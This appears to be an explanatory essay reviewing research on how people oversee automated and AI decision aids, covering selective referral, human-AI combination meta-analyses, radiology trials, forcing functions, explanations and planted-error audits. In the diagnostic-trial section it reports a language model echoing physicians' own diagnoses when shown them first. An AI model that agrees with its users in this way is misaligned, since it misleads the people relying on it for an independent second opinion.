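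The trade-off seemed much steeper when the machine made the decision as well as analysing the information. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of what is happening when they have to choose an action themselves. In a bank, this would favour software that works out how an applicant's income has changed, rather than software that displays "refuse".

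The evidence for the −0.90 figure is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have tested a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both. In the broader analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so their results do not suggest that a moderate amount is safe.

### Do professionals fall as hard?

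Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of the four, worsened in another and did not change in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a failure, and it found no effect.

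Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. A computer helped the crews carry out procedures, with varying degrees of automation. With more automation, the operators were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant rather than a failure of the automation. A valve failed to close, but the computer that supported the crews kept working. A good support system might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of how they would cope if the system itself gave a wrong instruction. They also objected that the measure of awareness tested whether operators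 knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real loss. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

The objection about the valve is persuasive, and it leaves very little evidence about professionals either way. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. The student experiments are still a reason to be cautious about letting a machine select decisions, at least where a person may suddenly have to take over. But a loan officer rarely has to take over mid-decision as a pilot does, so the more relevant risk for a bank is that the officer accepts a wrong recommendation.

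That risk also remains when a person makes the selection. In Anthropic's farming trial, the analysts made the final recommendation, but the agent had already influenced the choices that produced their estimate.

### Dividing the work by case

Selective referral avoids asking a person to supervise every decision. It works in four steps:

1. The machine gives an answer for each case, with a score for how confident it is.
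2. The organisation compares past scores with known outcomes, to find out how often the machine is right at each level of confidence.
3. It sets a threshold. Above it, the machine's answer stands.
4. A person decides every case below the threshold.

Suppose a person working alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The machine now settles the 800 clear cases and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. The person takes the 200 hard ones and gets 15 per cent of them wrong. If the person would have done equally well on those 200 before, the errors fall like this:

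| | Person decides everything | Selective referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 800 clear cases | 70 | 16 |
| Errors in 200 hard cases | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The whole gain comes from the clear cases, where the machine avoids most of the mistakes the person was making. The person is no better at the hard cases.

The arrangement is more accurate but harder to monitor. A supervisor who rechecked 40 of the person's 1,000 decisions could expect to find four errors. A supervisor who rechecked 40 of the machine's 800 would find an average of 0.8 errors, even without missing any, and would have a 45 per cent chance of finding none.

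If the machine gets worse and is wrong on 70 of the 800 clear cases, it loses its advantage over the person. An audit of 40 cases would still find one error or none about 12 per cent of the time. The supervisor has learned to expect that result, because it happened in 81 per cent of audits when the machine was good. Auditing 400 cases would make the change obvious, with about 35 errors instead of 8, but it would mean redoing half the work that the machine took over. The supervisor could instead combine the results of ten small audits, but would then notice the change ten batches late.

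The choice of threshold depends on the person as well as the machine. A case that the machine finds uncertain may be just as uncertain to a person, and referring it then costs time without preventing an error. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turn this into a rule for true-or-false questions:

> let the machine decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

Here x is the machine's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. If the estimates are accurate, the machine's best guess is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen the estimate gets the answer right. Suppose people are right on 88 per cent of the statements that the machine rates 95 per cent likely to be true. The machine alone would be right on 95 per cent, so it should decide those. If people are right on 70 per cent of the statements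 it rates 60 per cent likely to be true, a person should decide those, because the machine alone would be right on only 60 per cent.

They tested the rule with online participants who checked factual statements, using scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They first measured V(x), then used it to predict how five ways of dividing the work would perform with people. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

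The best policy let the AI settle the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people along with its score. This did better than leaving everything to the AI, but people did about as well on the referred statements without the score. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing up the cases rather than from people and the AI working on the same one.

This is partly because people gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight. The researchers attribute this to people's overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, though this made little difference to their accuracy.

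The case for referring decisions to people may weaken as the machine improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from the original participants' results and the new model's scores, without running a new experiment, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers.

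### Seeing only the hard cases

The example of 1,000 cases assumes that the person's error rate on hard cases stays at 15 per cent when they handle nothing else, but there is little direct evidence on whether it would. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, a blog post about software operations, argues that giving the machine all the easy work increases the mental load on people, and that they have to keep up with the pace the machine sets.

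A manager who counts only cases could overestimate how much work the machine saves. If a clear case takes 5 minutes and a hard one takes 15, the machine in the example removes 80 per cent of the cases but only 57 per cent of the work. Cutting the staff by 80 per cent would leave each remaining person with more than twice as much work as before, all of it on hard cases.

On the other hand, referral may help people notice problems. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applications are fraudulent and 40 of those are among the 200 that the machine refers. One in five of the files the officer reads is now fraudulent, up from one in 20. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so the officer may catch more of those 40 than before, but the other 10 are among the 800 applications that nobody reads.

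The officer's idea of a normal application may also change. An officer who sees fraud in a fifth of files could become too suspicious of honest applicants with untidy accounts. Mixing the 40 audit cases, unmarked, into the pile would give the officer some ordinary files for comparison and also check the machine.

In the example, the officer's error rate on hard cases would have to rise from 15 to 42 per cent before the arrangement made as many errors as the officer did alone. A smaller rise would still lead to more errors than the bank had planned for, and the bank wouldn't detect it by auditing only the machine.

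### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Organisations often keep a person and a machine on the same case because they expect the pair to do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different scales.

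People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The doctor in the earlier example also did slightly worse than the software alone, reaching 89.5 per cent with software that was right on 90 per cent.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks illustrates the difference.

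| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has confused two similar species. But a person who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling the AI, and will often do so when it is right.

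The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

In over 95 per cent of cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis is mainly about AI assistance. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In those, the two together did somewhat better than the better of the two alone, by 0.22, but three experiments are too few to show that dividing the task this way works.

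Most of the AI systems in the analysis were not generative, and all of them are now old. The losses may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

The hint has not held up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies.

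| Difference in standard deviations | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first figure in the update comes from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, but the second comes from only 171, because few researchers measure how well the AI does alone. In the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

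AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which would catch frequent mistakes but not necessarily occasional ones. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

Comparing a pair with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair, because the researchers learn which partner was better only from the results, and some will have come out ahead by luck. This should matter little where one partner is far ahead, as the AI was with hotel reviews, but it probably exaggerates the pair's shortfall where the two are close.

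### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

Ignoring an accurate AI is one reason people might fail to benefit from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports another, found in a study of 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

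The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent, so they could use information that the AI did not have.

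Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others, which the average does not show. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have a condition, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also improved their performance when they had been uncertain themselves, and worsened it when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. Someone who combined it correctly would follow this rule, with a weight of 1:

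> new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^weight

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not, given what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of the condition at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 3. The odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.5 would raise the odds only to about 5.2 to 1, or 84 per cent.

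The first mistake, giving the AI too little weight, is a form of under-reliance. By itself it cannot make a decision worse than having no AI, because the radiologist still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough.

The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray the radiologist had read. If the radiologist already puts the odds at 3 to 1 because of a shadow on the image, and the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the prediction may add nothing, in which case the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too sure of the diagnosis.

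Double counting can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30 per cent because of a faint mark that the radiologist has already examined and judged harmless. Because 30 per cent is three times the usual rate, the radiologist may treat it as new evidence and count the same mark twice. This would explain why unsure predictions worsened radiologists' decisions, especially when they had been confident that nothing was there.

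The experiment has important limits. The specialists could be wrong, and they had the clinical history, which the AI lacked. The AI also dated from 2019. But a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result, because offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Other experiments find that people make too little use of good advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people gave AI advice too little weight, as the radiologists had. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with an automated aid. They did not rely on the aid more as it became more reliable, so their use of it fell furthest short of the ideal when it was most reliable. That fits the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better at the task than the person.

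For radiology, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. The fact-checking experiment had a similar result. But the radiology conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. Without those mistakes, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

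Moehring described two ways to improve decisions that people make with AI in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One is to train people to combine the evidence better, which he called hard. The other is to train the AI to focus on information that people are not already using. Such an AI might be less accurate alone, but its predictions would add more to what a radiologist already knows.

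### Should anyone review a machine that does better alone?

If software is more accurate than the people who check it, an organisation could stop the routine checks. The hotel reviews are the simplest argument for doing so. Over 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would make 270 errors, and people with the AI would make 310. The website would be paying for checks that added 40 errors, and it might believe that those checks were a safeguard.

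People may also check less as they get used to a system, which makes their review less useful. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change.

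The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started looking less carefully. Agreement rates can't show which happened, and the death rate is little help because most patients survive or die for reasons unrelated to one reading. But if reviewers reject fewer of the AI's answers over time, a hospital should check whether the remaining rejections are correct, because if they aren't, the review is doing harm.

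The argument for keeping human review is that accuracy depends on the number of errors, not on how much each one costs. Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 loan decisions. Two of them cost the bank £50,000 each and the others cost £1,000 each, a total of £148,000. If loan officers review every decision, there are 60 errors, but only one costs £50,000, and the total falls to £109,000. The review makes the decisions less accurate but saves the bank £39,000, or £29,000 if each review costs £10.

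Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, provided that people can reduce the rare, serious errors. This is hard because people are bad at finding rare targets. If the officers in the example had caught neither of the expensive errors, the bank would have paid for the reviews and also lost more on ordinary mistakes. An organisation that keeps review for this reason should measure how many serious errors its reviewers catch.

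People are more likely to help where they have information that the machine lacks, as the radiologists did when they had the clinical history. This is a reason to refer unusual cases to them, but a confidence score identifies only cases that look unusual in the machine's data, so it may miss tidy forged accounts. A bank therefore also needs referral rules that don't depend on the score, such as having an officer read every application from a type of business that is rare in the software's data.

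Defenders of review also say that people should make the judgement calls, because these depend on values and a machine's accuracy can't settle them. People can make some of these choices once, for all cases. When a bank sets the threshold for refusing a loan, it decides how many sound businesses it is willing to turn away to avoid one default. That choice affects every applicant and probably deserves more of the managers' attention than the individual refusals.

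Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Someone who has been refused a loan may reasonably want a person who can explain the decision and change it. Routine review does this poorly if the reviewer approves hundreds of refusals a day and remembers none of them. The bank could instead let the software decide and have an officer reconsider any refusal an applicant disputes. The officer would need enough time to read the file and the authority to reverse the decision.

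Appeals work only for people who know that something has gone wrong. A borrower knows when a loan is refused, but a patient whose scan the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain until symptoms appear. A hospital that removes routine review therefore still needs someone to check a sample of the scans the software cleared.

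## What helps reviewers catch the machine's errors?

An organisation can try to make people better at reviewing a machine's work by changing when they see the machine's answer, what they see with it, or how it trains and tests them. Most of these changes take time, and some make people reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Suppose software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40 of the errors. A new procedure raises that to 60, but it also makes reviewers wrongly reject another 3 per cent of the 900 correct answers. The procedure prevents 20 errors and adds 27, so seven more of the final decisions are wrong. Researchers who measured only how many of the software's errors were caught would miss this.

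### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that pushes people to think a decision through when they might otherwise just accept the machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to procedures that doctors and pilots already use to interrupt quick judgements, such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

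In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. It explained each suggestion with figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity of flavour.

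In some versions, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately. In versions with a forcing step, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The arrangements also included working without AI, and each participant tried two of them.

| Right ingredient identified | No AI | AI's suggestion at once | AI's suggestion after a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
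| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much worse if they saw its suggestion at once. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of that loss, but they made no real difference across all the meals. Together, the two rows imply that people using the forcing steps identified the ingredient in about 67 per cent of the meals the AI got right, down from 72. They gained 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong and lost about 5 on the rest. If the AI had been right on 95 per cent of meals, the same gains and losses would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 points.

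The three steps did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer commit-first review to a short delay or a button. Participants found the AI more complex to use with a forcing step. They also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong with the arrangements they liked and trusted most, so a company that chose software by staff preference might well pick the wrong version.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the steps most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, but this is true only of the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On the ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts, with scores rising from 8 to 29 per cent for those people and from 9 to 26 per cent for the others.

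### Before or after the AI's diagnosis

Online workers choosing ingredients have little at stake and no training in the task. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the person or the machine answers first with 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

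In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered first, then saw the AI's diagnoses and could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a comparison in which the AI noted where the two sets of diagnoses agreed and criticised each one. Physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
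| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's diagnosis first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician's diagnosis first | 82% | 688 seconds |

The AI-first group scored 3 points higher after adjustment, but the confidence interval runs from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher. Its lead was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, at 9 points (1 to 16). Committing first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 9 per cent, though that difference could also be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds.

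These results are not strong evidence against commit-first review, because the trial wasn't designed to test whether physicians catch errors. The AI's advice contained no planted errors and was mostly good. The AI scored 87 per cent on its own, compared with 75 per cent for the commit-first group before they saw its advice, so a physician who adopted all its suggestions would have done well. Commit-first review should help most when the advice is wrong, and the trial included few such cases.

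In the trial, the commit-first group gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. After they saw the AI's answers, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

Committing first also seems to have influenced the AI. The physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently. But when Everett and colleagues later examined 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 commit-first cases and only one AI-first case. Language models tend to agree with their users, and a physician may mistake that agreement for an independent second opinion. A hospital could prevent this by storing the physician's answer separately and sending the AI only the case.

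### When a first answer is little better than a guess

In commit-first review, the person writes down an answer before seeing the machine's. If the answers differ, that is a warning to look again. The usefulness of this warning depends on how often the person is right.

Suppose software is right on 85 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers each commit to an answer before seeing the software's. One is right on 60 per cent of cases and the other on 90 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, 1,000 cases turn out like this:

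| | Reviewer right on 60% | Reviewer right on 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements with the software | 430 | 220 |
| Software is wrong | 90 | 135 |
| Reviewer is wrong | 340 | 85 |

The stronger reviewer is right in most disagreements with the software, so each one is worth rechecking. The weaker reviewer is wrong in about four out of five disagreements and, without other evidence, will do best by always switching to the software's answer. This raises the number of correct decisions from 600 to 850, but the reviewer still spends time on 1,000 first answers and catches none of the software's errors.

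Committing first may not have helped the physicians who classified heartbeats partly because they had little to go on besides a short recording. To benefit, a reviewer needs either good judgement or a way to investigate a disagreement, such as ordering another test or telephoning the applicant.

Reviewers' first answers can still help an organisation notice that a machine has got worse, but the reviewer's skill matters here too. If the software's accuracy falls from 85 to 60 per cent, the stronger reviewer's disagreements with it nearly double, from 220 to 420. The weaker reviewer's disagreements rise only from 430 to 480, which a manager could easily overlook.

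### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A designer can make checking easier instead of asking people to do more work. Explaining the machine's answer might help, but in many experiments explanations have failed to reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that they failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. People weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, as the loan officer did when deciding whether to read a file.

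They tested this by having participants work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route drawn through the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The line made no difference in small mazes, presumably because people could find the exit almost at a glance. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either, although the researchers had expected one. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the line accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

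Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. People had to trace the directions through the maze step by step. People also accepted fewer of the AI's errors when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

In one version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can mark the exact point where it went wrong could also correct its answer, so this result mainly shows that people will reject advice they can see is wrong.

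Even the ordinary line had an advantage over most explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model that gives the wrong diagnosis may support it with true statements about the patient and leave out the symptom that contradicts it, so a doctor could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

In September 2026, trade publications reported on a field experiment in which AI explanations made people's decisions worse (for example, Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington led the experiment and had already described it in two papers in 2025.

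*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, during a competition for ideas to make health care fairer. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to decide which of 48 entries met the minimum standard for the next round. Screeners worked without AI, with only a "pass" or "fail" from GPT-4, or with GPT-4's recommendation and its written reasons. Each screener worked under two of these conditions, chosen at random.

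Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. People followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they saw its written reasons, if the criterion was a matter of opinion. Seeing the reasons made no difference if the criterion was factual. Experts were swayed as easily as the other volunteers.

The second paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. It reports that AI recommendations improved people's decisions, and that adding written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often without improving their decisions further. The later version seems more negative. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, recommendations alone brought people's decisions closer to those of four experts,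 but adding reasons removed that improvement. People who saw reasons for rejecting an entry rejected more of the entries the experts would have kept.

The accounts agree that the AI's reasons made people follow it more without improving their decisions, but disagree about whether the reasons did harm or merely failed to help. Decision quality is also harder to measure here than in a maze, where reaching the exit is a clear result. Four experts can be wrong about an untried idea, and when a criterion is a matter of opinion, a screener who disagrees with them may have made a defensible judgement.

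These reasons may have helped less than the line in the maze because they took more effort to check. If an AI writes that a project has no partner in the country where it will operate, a screener can look for one in the application. But to check a claim that the project is not original enough, the screener has to assess its originality from scratch, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

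Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. They may have checked the reasons and found them weak, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support.

### Explanations for doctors

Some explanations do help professionals. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways a language model can explain a diagnosis to physicians. Physicians did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, with a reported advantage of 7.2 per cent over a diagnosis without explanation and 9.7 per cent over a list of possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gives physicians specific claims to check against the patient's results, which may be why it did better than the list.

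MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Primary care clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and wrong predictions did not mislead them. Members of the public became more accurate with AI, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

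HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the findings may favour asking users to commit to a first answer before they see the AI's. That might suit clinicians, but people with no medical training deferred to the AI most. Their first answers would often be close to guesses, so committing to them would give little protection against the AI's errors.

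Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results when they reviewed 22 published experiments that measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. Many of the experiments tried explanations or other aids, which helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Only two of the 22 used people with relevant expertise, so the results are weak evidence of how a radiologist or loan officer would respond.

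### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues had found that physicians trained in AI still followed errors planted in a chatbot's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they tested a nudge, which is a small change to how a choice looks that leaves people free to choose as before. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had taken a course in using such models.

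Half of the reviewers saw only the recommendations. Whenever the others opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light with a rating for that recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 per cent, for example, an average of 85 would give a red light and 95 an orange one.

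Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The physicians only had to glance at a light, so the nudge probably took little of their time, but the hospital would have to run three more models for every recommendation.

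"Nudge" may be a misleading name for what helped. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could only make physicians more cautious in general. The light added information from three other models about which recommendations to doubt. Some physicians may have thought harder when they saw a red light, while others may have just trusted the light over the recommendation. The trial tested the figure and the light together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

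The light may also work less well outside the trial. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, but they are less likely to spot one that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also generated the original recommendations. If all the raters make the same mistake, the light turns green for a wrong answer, and a physician who has learned to rely on the light may check that answer less closely than one who never had it.

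### Training people on the machine's failures

An organisation can warn its staff that a machine makes mistakes, or let them experience some. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared the two in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Everyone learned that the software could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

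Participants who had seen the machine fail later checked more of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, but still not all of them. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it is better evidence about how much people check than about whether they avoid acting on a wrong diagnosis.

A warning about the machine's errors soon loses its effect on reviewers after many checks that find nothing wrong. Seeing an error, or being fooled by one, probably affects them for longer, but that effect may also fade once they return to a machine that is nearly always right.

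It matters which of the machine's failures reviewers see in training. If a bank shows a new loan officer ten of its software's worst blunders, the officer may start to distrust all its scores, including the accurate ones. The bank would do better to mix failures with successes and to choose failures typical of the software, such as low scores for sound businesses whose owners have irregular incomes. The officer then learns that checking is worthwhile and where to look for errors. This training might take an afternoon, plus another whenever a new version of the software makes different mistakes.

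### Planting known errors

Airport security trains screeners to spot rare targets while they work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then sees a message that the weapon was a test, whether they reported it or missed it. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and managers learn how many of the test weapons screeners find.

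A bank or hospital could do the same by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. It would already know that the planted ones were wrong, so it could measure the detection rate directly, without waiting years for outcomes.

If a hospital plants 50 errors over a few months and its doctors catch 30, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent. But luck has a large effect with only 50 tests, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. If the doctors catch 25 of 50 the next year, the hospital can't conclude that they have become less careful. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent.

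The hospital can use the rate to estimate how many real errors the doctors missed. Without the planted errors, it would know only about the ones they caught. If the doctors caught 12 of the software's own errors in the same months, and that was 60 per cent of them, the software made about 20 errors and the doctors missed about 8. The ends of the interval give a range of about 5 to 14 missed errors.

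This calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If a planner swaps the left lung for the right, the error is easy to spot, and doctors could catch 90 per cent of such errors while missing most of the subtle ones. Old cases in which the software is known to have been wrong are a better source of test errors. The hospital should also count how often doctors reject correct recommendations.

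Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it. If the software is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong recommendations from 1 per cent to nearly 6. That should make doctors less likely to miss errors or stop looking for them. Only a trial with real errors would show how much of this benefit carries over from baggage screening to diagnosis.

At 3 minutes each, 50 planted cases would take two and a half hours of doctors' time, which is little if several doctors share the work. The bigger concern is that a planted error could reach a patient, so the software has to withdraw it as soon as the doctor responds, before anyone prescribes a drug or books an operation. This is easier if the planted cases are all old ones and don't involve current patients. If managers use the results to punish individuals, doctors may also resent the tests and focus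 on spotting which cases are planted.

### What the assistant itself could do

Developers can build some of these remedies into an AI assistant because it converses with the user. The assistant could ask for the user's view before giving its own, present the best case for each option, or point out where it has made a judgement call.

An assistant that asks for the user's view before giving its own is using a form of commit-first review. This has the same limits as other forms, and the user's view can also influence the assistant's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses were much more likely to match the physician's when the AI had read the physician's first. An assistant that repeats the user's view makes the user more confident without adding anything. It would do better to work out its answer before reading the user's.

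Researchers have proposed giving reviewers reasons on both sides but seem to have tested this less. Okoone reports that the researchers who ran the innovation experiment suggest showing reasons for accepting an entry alongside reasons for rejecting it. Some related evidence comes from software that suggested treatments to 402 American primary care doctors. Those offered two or more alternatives chose a better treatment 62 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those offered one, according to RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025). However, the longer lists may have contained more good treatments, and the doctors saw a choice of treatments rather than arguments for and against one. Reading both sides also takes longer, and a user in a hurry may read only the first.

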